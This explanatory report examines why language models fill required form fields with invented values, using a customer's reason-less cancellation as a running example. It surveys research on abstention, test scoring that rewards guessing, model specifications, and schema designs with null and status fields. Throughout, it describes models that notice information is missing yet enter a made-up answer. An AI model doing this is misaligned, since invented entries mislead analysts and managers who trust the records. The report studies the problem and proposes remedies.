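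The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how these rules apply to AI, but the rules remain. One circular barred lenders from using complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). A second applied the ban on ticking the closest reason to lenders that use AI (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The ban is still in the appendix, and the accuracy requirement is still in the commentary.

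The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* lists the core changes, which concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants and special credit programmes, not the duty to give reasons. A separate rule of May 2026 removed denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders must report to the bureau, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, but that rule does not concern notices to applicants.

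*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that restates the duty for lenders using machine learning. This could be a mix-up with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, whose number and content are very similar.

### Is a false reason better than none?

Monperrus thinks a required reason is useful even if the model lies, because the lie is then on record beside the action. Monperrus calls this "strictly better than a command with no story at all". The opposing view is that an invented reason hides the gap that an empty field would show the reader.

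Which view is right depends largely on whether the approver checks the reason. Suppose the servers in Preloop's example are working normally and the agent invented the errors. An approver who checks the servers will discover this and stop the restart, perhaps sooner than if they had seen only the command. But an approver who trusts the reason may allow a restart they would have questioned without it, so "strictly better" is too strong.

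Dana's cancellation is a harder case for Monperrus's view, because a blank would be more useful there than the entry "too expensive". An analyst who counts the reasons in a database usually doesn't have the original messages, and nothing in that entry would prompt anyone to look for them.

Researchers could partly settle whether agents' logs should require reasons by measuring whether reviewers catch more bad commands with the reasons or without them. Monperrus, Preloop and Tzolov report no such comparison.

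## Why do models leave an "unknown" option unused, and what makes them take it?

An "unknown" option helps only if the model uses it. Under constrained decoding, Usman's five open-weight models never used it when asked for a mood, a theme or a quotation. One possible cause is that developers train and select models on tests that give points for a correct guess but none for "I don't know". Models also sometimes detect that information is missing but answer anyway.

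### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining (declining to answer), and takes away c points for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

points. This is better than the 0 points for abstaining whenever

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer carries no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is 0, so any guess that might be right is worth making. With a 1-point penalty, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 0.5. With a 3-point penalty, the threshold is 0.75.

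If the model's best guess for Dana, "too expensive", has a 40% chance of being right, entering it earns 0.4 points on average when c is 0, but loses 0.2 points when c is 1 and 1.4 points when c is 3. The arithmetic is the same for a form as for an exam, except that the phone company has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong reason. Software that checks only the format can't penalize wrong reasons, because it accepts "too expensive" whether or not it is true.

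### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models count only right answers, so "unknown" scores the same as a wrong answer. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but abstains when unsure, and developers who choose between models by these scores will favour guessing. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

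They also explain where the wrong guesses come from. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once in the text, the researchers' proof implies that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Dana's reason is an extreme case because it appears in no text. The proof covers only the first stage, however, and later training could teach the model to abstain. The researchers' argument about scoring is meant to explain why it often doesn't.

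*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), an updated version of the argument published in *Nature*, examines ten influential tests and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any real credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading guide could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

The article also shows how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini.

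Stating a penalty for wrong answers makes models abstain more. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for abstaining, and all four abstained more when the credit was higher. But they were still far too confident. At the credit levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

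Having a model answer the same question twice and abstain if its answers disagree also reduced errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the average score with a 1-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52. But accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, which would make the model look worse on most leaderboards. The model would not abstain in Dana's case if it wrote "too expensive" both times.

Training on human preferences may encourage guessing, as scoring does. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people comparing answers often favour a confident, fluent one over a hedged one, so the model can learn that sounding sure earns a higher reward. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of training reduced some hallucinations, so its overall effect is unclear.

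There seems to be no published rebuttal of the argument about scoring, but the argument has limits. It shows what the tests reward, but not how much those rewards affect models' behaviour. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two-thirds of the SimpleQA questions even though the same leaderboards existed when OpenAI developed it. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The *Nature* article acknowledges that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model trained to answer every exam question may well fill in every required field too, but the researchers did not test forms.

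### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a penalty of c = 1. It also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

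At the end of October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in the same period, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November. Leading models therefore differ widely in how readily they answer "I don't know".

The ranking also depends on the scoring, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its main score was 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong and that its hallucination rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right, but it made so few errors that its main score was 54, the best of any model.

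The rate can fall without accuracy falling too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was no less accurate. These rates can't be compared with later ones, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

These questions come without a text to read and ask about facts a model may remember, whereas Dana's reason is missing from a message the model can read. The rates are therefore at most a hint about which models to try first. A model that is honest in prose may also still make up an answer in a required field, as GPT-5.5 did in Usman's experiment.

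### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model that invents something to fill a gap may have missed the gap, or noticed it and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They gave two open-weight models questions, mostly in mathematics, science, history and medicine, that lacked information needed to answer them. Another model read each reasoning trace to check whether the tested model had noticed that information was missing, then checked whether it had abstained in its final answer.

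DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised that something was missing in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Both models therefore abstained in about 40% of the cases where they recognised the gap.

The same figures show that failing to notice the gap was the more common problem. DeepSeek showed no sign of noticing it in about 55% of cases, and noticed it but answered anyway in about 27%. For Qwen, the shares were 47% and 32%. A model can notice a gap without mentioning it in its trace, so the true share of unnoticed gaps may be smaller.

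This applies to forms better than the factual tests do, because Dana's message also lacks what the question asks for. A model could write "the customer gives no reason" in its reasoning trace and still enter "too expensive". However, Gu and colleagues' models were free to abstain in their own words. A closed list without an unknown option would have prevented that, even if the models had noticed that the information was missing.

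### When none of the options is right

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested a format closer to a closed list. They took 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions with ten options each and removed the right option. The model could choose one of the nine wrong options or answer "ABSTAIN". The scoring rule in the prompt gave 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Dividing the 1-point penalty by the 4-point reward gives c = 0.25, so guessing would score better than abstaining on average only if the chance of being right was above 20%.

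To exclude questions that a model couldn't solve, Kim and Jung used only those it had answered correctly three times out of three when the right option was listed. They compared three prompts. The first gave only the scoring and told the model to maximise its expected score. The second gave the scoring and added "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN." The third gave the scoring and added "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." The table shows how often each model still chose a wrong option.

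| Model | Scoring only | "If you are unsure" | "If none … is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

The instruction about being unsure helped three models a little and made the other three slightly or clearly worse. The instruction about the choices helped all six. A likely reason is that a model that has just solved a problem has an answer that isn't on the list, so the instruction about the choices fits its situation better than the one about being unsure.

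Two of GPT-5-mini's answers show what happened when that instruction failed. In one, the model correctly calculated a sum of about 1.582, then chose 1.618 as the closest option. In the other, it found that the answer was 3, noted that 3 wasn't an option, and decided that "the intended answer must be 6" because 6 is the answer to a similar, better-known problem. It assumed that the question contained a mistake and that one of the options had to be right.

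That could be a sensible bet if the model estimated a more than 20% chance that an examiner would accept 6. But the models don't seem to have based their choices on such odds. When Kim and Jung halved or doubled the penalty, which moved the threshold to 11% or 33%, the rates changed by less than two percentage points. They also cite *RiskEval*, another test from 2026, in which models that had expressed doubt often answered anyway, even when the penalty was high.

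In the *Nature* experiment, by contrast, stated stakes did make models abstain more. Its thresholds covered a much wider range, from 0 to 90%, and its questions tested memory, where a model's confidence can vary. When a model has identified every option as wrong, the size of the penalty shouldn't matter, because any penalty is a reason to abstain.

Even with the better instruction, newer or larger models still chose wrong options, GPT-5 in 10.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. Mathematics may be an easy case, because a model can check its own answer against the list. On 340 questions from a mix of subjects, GPT-5-mini's rate was 42.2%, more than three times its rate in mathematics, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

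Reasoning before answering helped some models. When Kim and Jung asked for the answer alone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate rose from 13.6% to 69.5% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 27.6% to 58.4%, while GPT-5-mini's barely changed. A form that a model must fill in without reasoning first could cause the same problem.

The wording probably has a similar effect in forms. With "If the message gives no reason, choose 'not stated'", the model can check Dana's message for a reason, while with "if you are unsure" it has to judge its own confidence. The exact rates don't carry over, because in the mathematics questions the model had a right answer that wasn't listed, and Dana's message gives it no answer to compare with the list.

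### Training a model to abstain

Researchers have tried to train this behaviour for several years. In 2023, the *R-Tuning* method sorted training questions by whether a model could already answer them, then taught the model to express uncertainty about those it couldn't. In 2025, *AbstentionBench* combined 20 sets of questions, including some with missing details, false premises or answers that nobody knows, and found that training a model to reason could make it worse at abstaining. Researchers have since started to train the reasoning as well as the final answer.

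Gu and colleagues trained their two models to judge first whether a question contains enough information. If a model judges the question unanswerable, it has to stop and abstain. They compared this method, which they call *Judge-Then-Solve*, with an instruction to check for missing information first and with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The table shows how often each model abstained on incomplete questions and how often it answered complete questions correctly.

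| Method | DeepSeek, abstained | DeepSeek, correct | Qwen, abstained | Qwen, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Instruction only | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 90.3% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The instruction alone raised abstention about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did. Judge-Then-Solve raised it further, and models trained with it abstained more than 99% of the time once they had detected a gap. Qwen was no better at detecting gaps than with the instruction alone, so nearly all its remaining failures are gaps it missed.

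The gains had a cost. After training with Judge-Then-Solve, DeepSeek gave no answer to 7.6% of the complete questions, and Qwen to 5.3%. The rewards had tried to prevent this. On an incomplete question, abstaining earned 1 point and answering earned 0. On a complete question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. If a model thinks that a question is incomplete with probability q, and would answer it correctly 90% of the time if it were complete, abstaining pays when

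q − (1 − q) > 0.9(1 − q)

This means q has to be above about 0.66, so the reward favored abstaining only when the model was fairly sure that something was missing. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models typically recognised a gap in the question within the first quarter of the reasoning trace but kept reasoning. Some of the later reasoning filled the gap with estimates. For instance, if a question left out the number of students on a campus, a model might assume a common figure and calculate with it, much as a model might give Dana a common reason for leaving.

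Their reward discourages this extra reasoning:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the position of the first sentence that recognises missing information. Suppose a model recognises the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It gets about 0.92 if it stops after sentence 12, and about 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40.

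Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters this way. The average gain in abstention is reported as 14.7% in the abstract but as 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the results section. Reasoning traces became 44% shorter, and accuracy on complete questions fell by only 0.03. A simpler penalty on total length also raised abstention, but accuracy fell by 0.09.

Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because a reward for correct responses alone also made the models abstain more, with an accuracy loss of only 0.02. The new reward's main advantage was achieving this with much less text. The researchers tested only free-form answers and left multiple-choice tasks to future work, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would also choose null or "not stated" in a required field.

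## What should a model do when the form leaves no room for "unknown"?

The model doesn't have to pick one of the four reasons for Dana unless a filter enforces the phone company's form. It can break the format, or use the "other" option or notes field that many real forms have. Each of these responses has drawbacks, which affect different people.

### Five possible responses

Suppose the company adds "other" to the list and a text field called `notes` to the form.

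| Response | What the software receives | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enter "too expensive" | A valid record that looks like a stated reason | Anyone who relies on the company's figures |
| Enter "other" | A valid record with a vague reason | Analysts, who can't separate unlisted reasons from missing ones |
| Enter a value and explain in `notes` | A valid record with a caveat beside it | Anyone who uses the value without reading the note |
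| Refuse in prose | Text that it can't read as a record | The company's staff, and Dana if the failure delays her cancellation |
| Return a refusal in an agreed format | A message that it can recognise and pass to a person | The developer who builds this, and the staff who follow up |

"Other" means that Dana had a reason outside the list, but she may well have left over the price. On the American credit form, "Other, specify" is for a reason that the lender knows. Still, an analyst is more likely to question a large "other" category than 300 invented price complaints.

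A note works if people read it. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example in which a developer wants some code translated into JavaScript and wants only valid code back (OpenAI, 2025). The approved answer begins with a code comment naming the environment the program is meant to run in. The comment fits the format and lets the programmer see what the model assumed. Similarly, a clerk who opens Dana's record can read the note "customer gave no reason", but the note won't appear in a chart made from the reasons column.

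If the model refuses in prose instead of filling in the form, the software doesn't get the account number or the end date, even though only the reason is missing. If nobody follows up on the failed record, Dana may go on paying after 1 March for a plan she asked to cancel. And if the software retries until the model supplies a reason, the record still ends up with an invented one.

A machine-readable refusal avoids most of this, but the developer has to plan for it. Opus answered Usman's tickets in JSON of its own design. Software that expected the original fields would still have failed, but a person reading the error log would have found the cause quickly.

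### Is a value in a form an assertion?

A manager who sees "too expensive" in a column headed "cancellation reason" reads it as the same claim a clerk would make by writing "Dana left because the plan was too expensive" in a report. The manager can't see that the model had only four options.

OpenAI's honesty rule covers such readers. By default, the model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", whether through intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. A model that enters "too expensive" after noticing that Dana gave no reason is withholding information the manager would want, even though the entry isn't intentionally untrue.

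On the other hand, a student who guesses in a multiple-choice exam isn't lying, because the examiner knows that some answers are guesses. Similarly, if the developer writes "choose the most likely reason, even if the customer doesn't state one", the developer knows that "too expensive" is only the model's best estimate. OpenAI accepts this kind of exception in an example where a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, commenting that "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

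That defence covers only the people who know about the arrangement. The developer knows the column holds estimates, but a manager who gets a chart titled "Why customers leave" probably doesn't. In that case the person who removed the label misled the manager, and the model did what the developer asked.

A form without an "unknown" option isn't in itself a request for guesses, because the developer may have forgotten the option or assumed that every customer gives a reason. So it seems right to treat a value as an assertion unless the developer has asked for estimates. It makes little sense to call the entry a lie if a filter kept the model from writing anything else. But the entry still misleads the manager as much as a lie would, and the developer is responsible for it.

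A model has less excuse for inventing an entry when the field is for its own reason, because such a field usually accepts free text. The model can write that it can't confirm what determined its decision.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 Model Spec says that if the best answer doesn't fit the requested format, the model should usually give the best answer that does. If it can't follow the format without violating a higher-level instruction, it should refuse, using the format's own way of refusing if there is one. If there isn't one, it should "simply break format and refuse in text". In OpenAI's example, a user demands a yes or no on whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. Either answer could disclose private information, so the model declines in a sentence.

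OpenAI ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. The honesty rule is a default at the user's level, so the developer's schema outranks it. On this reading, the model should fill in the field on Dana's form.

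But OpenAI adds that the honesty rule "cannot be overridden implicitly", so a developer who wants the model to mislead people has to tell it to. In one example, the developer of a bot named Fred instructs it to deny knowing whether it is based on GPT-4. A list of four reasons contains no such instruction, so on this reading the honesty rule still applies and the model should break the format, though the text also fits the other reading.

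Other parts of the 2025 edition favour filling in the field. A developer who supplies a JSON schema signals that software will read the answer, so the model should keep to the exact format, ask no clarifying questions and go ahead despite some ambiguity. In one example, a developer asks for type annotations on a function that probably contains a bug, and wants only the code back. The approved answer leaves the bug in and doesn't mention it, although in a chat the model should point it out. But a missing reason is a bigger problem than ambiguity, because no reading of Dana's message supplies one.

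OpenAI also ranks answers by how well they handle uncertainty. From best to worst, the order is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A closed list doesn't allow hedging. If "too expensive" has a 40% chance of being right, entering it gives a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, while giving no answer guarantees the middle one. The ranking isn't enough to decide between these options because it doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one above it.

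In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer gives the reasons that reports have suggested, adds a possible one and says that none has been officially confirmed. OpenAI rejects an answer that states a single reason as fact, and one that says only "I'm not really sure". The approved answer takes several sentences, which Dana's four options don't allow.

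A later update to the Spec, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That guidance could apply to `cancellation_reason`, whose name presupposes a reason.

The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged and that the new edition is similar to the old one in practice. That comparison covers the documents as a whole, so some clauses on formats and honesty may have been reworded or removed.

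In one example from the new edition, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model helps a user compare job offers. It may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. A database entry of "too expensive" that is not marked as an assumption meets neither condition.

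The second example is closer to a reason field. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, even though only a false reason would succeed. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. But that lie would cheat the airline out of money, and the model has a user to report back to, while a program that processes cancellations overnight may have nobody to tell.

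Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes it as a set of principles meant to guide the model's behaviour and make its values more transparent. In thezvi's comparison, OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. An honest model has good reason not to invent Dana's motive, but a conscientious one might also hesitate to break a form that a customer's cancellation depends on. The emphasis on character therefore doesn't settle the conflict by itself.

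OpenAI's published standard is also an aim more than a description. CNA reports that the company's current models do not yet fully reflect it.

### When breaking the format does more harm

A developer can't easily build on a component that may or may not return a record, depending on the case. According to the dottxt case study published by JSON Schema, a model might return valid JSON 95% of the time, and the other 5% can halt an entire data pipeline. Dottxt sells software that prevents such failures, so it has an interest in making them sound serious. Still, if each record has a 5% chance of failing and a program stops at the first failure, it will finish a batch of 100 records only 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100).

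Models also sometimes abstain on questions they can answer. If a model breaks the format in one of these cases, it stops the system unnecessarily.

Sometimes a wrong answer does less harm than a missing one. Suppose a hospital program requires an urgency level for each new patient, and a referral letter is too garbled to show one. If the model refuses in prose, the patient might not appear in the queue at all. Entering "urgent" is safer, even though the letter doesn't support it, because a nurse will look at the patient soon.

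The usual reply is that people can repair a failure they can see. If the model refuses in prose, the refusal leaves an error in the log, and a clerk can then write to Dana to ask for the reason. Nobody has cause to check an invented reason, because the record looks ordinary, and the company may have deleted the original messages by the time somebody becomes suspicious.

The reply holds only if somebody sees the error. Some programs catch errors and drop the record, so the failure can go as unnoticed as an invented reason. A refusal during testing does little harm and shows the developer that the form lacks an option, but the same refusal after launch may hold up real customers. Consistent refusals are also easier to plan for. A developer would notice on the first day that Haiku refuses forms like Usman's every time. Opus refused most of them but not all, and a short test could miss some of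 what it does with the rest.

OpenAI's new edition warns, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that a model fails in the cases that people "did not fully anticipate" if it follows instructions only literally, and substitutes its own judgement for theirs if it privately decides what they really want. A form without an unknown option is often a case that the developer didn't anticipate. The model therefore has good reason to tell the developer about the gap, but that doesn't make it a good judge of whether to stop the system.

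The case for a visible failure seems stronger in ordinary record-keeping, where a person can deal with a failed record the next day, than in systems like the hospital's, where something has to happen at once.

### Which facts should decide

If the developer has asked for estimates, the model should give its best one, and doing so is honest. If the developer hasn't asked for estimates but a note will appear wherever the value does, the model can fill the field and add a note, which is honest enough and keeps the output valid.

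The hard cases are those with neither, and there the stakes should decide. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, W the cost of an unmarked wrong value and B the cost of breaking the format. Guessing is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × W < B

Suppose that a guess has a 0.4 chance of being right and a failed record costs the phone company £3 in staff time. If a wrong reason in Dana's record does £1 of harm, a guess costs £0.60 on average, so the model should guess. Now suppose that an insurer's form requires a `refusal_reason`, which the insurer prints in a letter to the customer. A wrong reason might lead the customer to spend £200 on a hopeless appeal. If the chance of being right and the cost of a failed record are the same as before, a guess costs £120 on average, so the model should refuse.

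The harm in Dana's case can grow when the company counts its records. If the model guesses for 600 customers and gets 360 wrong, and the false total leads to a price cut that costs the company £36,000, each wrong entry has done another £100 of harm.

The model usually has no access to these figures, or to information about whether the software stops at the first error, who reads the notes or what happens to the column later. The developer knows these things or can find them out, and can add them to the prompt in a sentence or two.

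Without that information, a model that can write freely should keep as much of the record usable as possible. It could return Dana's account number and end date with null as the reason, even though the form doesn't allow null. Phi-4 did much the same in Usman's test when told not to guess. Strict software will still reject the record, but a clerk who finds it can cancel Dana's plan on time and see which answer is missing.

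## How should a format let a model say that it does not know?

A better form would let the model follow the format without inventing a reason for Dana. The phone company could let the model leave the field out, enter null, pick an "unknown" option, fill in a separate status field or return a refusal that software can read. Much of the published advice on these designs comes from practitioners' experience, and researchers have tested only parts of it.

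### Five designs

If `cancellation_reason` is optional, the model can return just Dana's account number and end date. Nothing in that record is false, but a reader can't tell whether the model found no reason or didn't look for one. dottxt recommends requiring the few fields that the software can't work without and making the rest optional, because later programs can't rely on anything in a form where every field is optional. dottxt is a vendor and gives no measurements to support this advice. Optional fields also don't work with OpenAI's Structured Outputs, which requires every field.

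A null shows that the model reached the field, so *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extracting data from PDF files, scores a value, a null and a missing field as three different states. It counts an omission when the model leaves out a value that the document contains, and a hallucination when the model enters a value where the right answer is null. But a null doesn't show why the value is missing. Dana's silence, an ambiguous sentence and an attachment that failed to load all produce the same null. The field must also accept a real null, or the model may write the word "null" as text and the database will store it as a reason.

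An "unknown" option in the closed list can be more specific, because the list can contain both "not stated" and "unclear". But an analyst may count it as one of the real reasons, since it appears among them, and many models ignore it. Usman recommends using a linter, a program that scans schemas for known mistakes, to flag every required closed list without such an option. Usman says this would have caught every case of 100% fabrication in the study. It would have caught GPT-5.5's, but it would have missed six open-weight models that fabricated in every trial even when the list included the option.

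A format can include a status field where the model records whether the message gives a reason, followed by a field for the reason itself. The status field can also record why a value is missing, so the list of reasons contains only reasons. Because the status comes first, it can influence what the model writes next. The two fields can contradict each other, for example with "not stated" followed by "too expensive", but a program can detect that.

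A machine-readable refusal is a separate record that the model returns instead of the normal one. JSON Schema's `anyOf` keyword allows a value to match any one of several schemas, so a developer can offer both an ordinary record and an `insufficient_info` record. A contributor to *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests this to a user whose invoice form came back full of invented values although the input was empty. The contributor argues that once the model has started on the invoice, each completed field makes the next one more plausible. This is only one person's explanation, and the user couldn't reproduce the problem when calling the model directly. The design suits an empty message, but in Dana's case it would discard the account number and end date because the reason is missing.

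### Why "not stated" and "not asked" are different answers

Hospitals have dealt with missing values for much longer than language models have existed. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, has 15 codes for them, listed in HL7's *valueset data absent reason*. (HL7 is the organisation that maintains the standard.) Five of the codes carry over easily to the phone company:

| FHIR code | Meaning | Example |
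|---|---|---|
| `not-asked` | The process never led to the value | Dana cancelled by email and nobody asked why |
| `asked-unknown` | The source was asked but doesn't know | Dana's son cancels for her and doesn't know her reason |
| `asked-declined` | The source was asked but wouldn't answer | Dana told a clerk that she would rather not say |
| `temp-unknown` | The value may become known | The company has written to Dana and is waiting |
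| `not-applicable` | No proper value exists | The company closed the account itself |

The first four codes belong to a broader code, `unknown`, for a value that should exist but that nobody has. A program that doesn't need the detail can treat all four as `unknown`. The code `not-applicable` is not in that group because there is no value to find.

Each code calls for a different response. The company can ask Dana for her reason if nobody has, but should not ask again if she declined to give one. It should exclude accounts it closed itself from any count of customers' reasons. If most of the blanks are coded `not-asked`, adding a question to the cancellation page might fill them, but changing the model would not.

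FHIR's missing-data code `masked` marks information withheld for privacy or security. HL7's *codesystem data absent reason* warns that using this code may itself breach confidentiality, presumably because it reveals that such information exists.

FHIR has no exact code for "unclear". Suppose a customer writes "After last month, I've had enough". The customer hints at a reason, so "not stated" would be wrong, but they could mean the bill or the helpdesk. The nearest code is `as-text`, which refers the reader to the written record. A person who knows what happened last month may be able to work out the reason from that.

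A model that reads only Dana's message can detect that it gives no reason, but not whether a clerk asked her for one yesterday. It should therefore report only what the message shows, and the company's software should add "not asked" or "declined" from its own records. This also keeps the model's list of options short, which helps because models are unreliable at fine distinctions. Murin's models, for example, often disagreed about whether a medical note ruled out a problem or never mentioned it.

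### The cancellation form, rewritten

This is the schema that forces a reason:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "account_number": { "type": "string" },
    "end_date": { "type": "string" },
    "cancellation_reason": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["too expensive", "missing feature",
               "poor support", "switched to a competitor"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["account_number", "end_date", "cancellation_reason"],
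  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The new version still requires every field, so it also suits services that insist on that:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "account_number": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "end_date": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "reason_status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["not_stated", "unclear", "stated", "not_applicable"],
      "description": "Does the message say why the customer is leaving? Use not_applicable if the customer is not cancelling."
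    },
    "reason_quote": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "Exact words from the message that give or hint at the reason. Null if there are none."
    },
    "cancellation_reason": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "enum": ["too expensive", "missing feature", "poor support",
               "switched to a competitor", "other", null],
      "description": "The category that fits the quotation. Null unless reason_status is stated."
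    }
  },
  "required": ["account_number", "end_date", "reason_status",
               "reason_quote", "cancellation_reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last field includes null in both its type and its list of allowed values because JSON Schema checks both. "Other" now means only that the customer gave a reason outside the list. The account number and end date also accept null, since a customer can forget to give those as easily as a reason.

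Suppose that Tom also cancels, and writes "I'm leaving because the price has gone up twice this year". If the model reads both messages correctly, the two forms give these results:

| Field | Dana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Old form: `cancellation_reason` | "too expensive" | "too expensive" |
| New form: `reason_status` | "not_stated" | "stated" |
| New form: `reason_quote` | null | "the price has gone up twice this year" |
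| New form: `cancellation_reason` | null | "too expensive" |

In the old form, nothing distinguishes Dana's invented reason from Tom's real one. In the new form, the model has already written "not_stated" and a null by the time it reaches Dana's `cancellation_reason`, so it is likely to write another null. The filter would still allow "too expensive" there because this schema doesn't link the fields, so a program has to check afterwards that they agree.

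### Checking the quotation

The check needs no second model:

```python
def tidy(text):
    return " ".join(text.split()).lower()

def passes(record, message):
    status = record["reason_status"]
    quote = record["reason_quote"]
    reason = record["cancellation_reason"]
    if status in ("not_stated", "not_applicable"):
        return quote is None and reason is None
    words = tidy(quote or "")
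    if words == "" or words not in tidy(message):
        return False
    return (reason is not None) == (status == "stated")
```

If the model gives "it costs too much" as a quotation from Dana's message, the program searches the message, doesn't find those words and rejects the record. But if the model supports "too expensive" with the quotation "please cancel my mobile plan", the record passes, because Dana did write that. A person still has to check the record, but they would notice at once that the quotation has nothing to do with price, which is an improvement on the old form.

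*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) ran the same kind of search on 5.4 million quotations about plants, aquatic species and exotic pets, and found 90.12% of them word for word in the source text. More than a third of the failures came from one field whose evidence was in a part of the database that the program didn't search. A failed match is therefore a reason to check again, but doesn't prove that the model invented the quotation.

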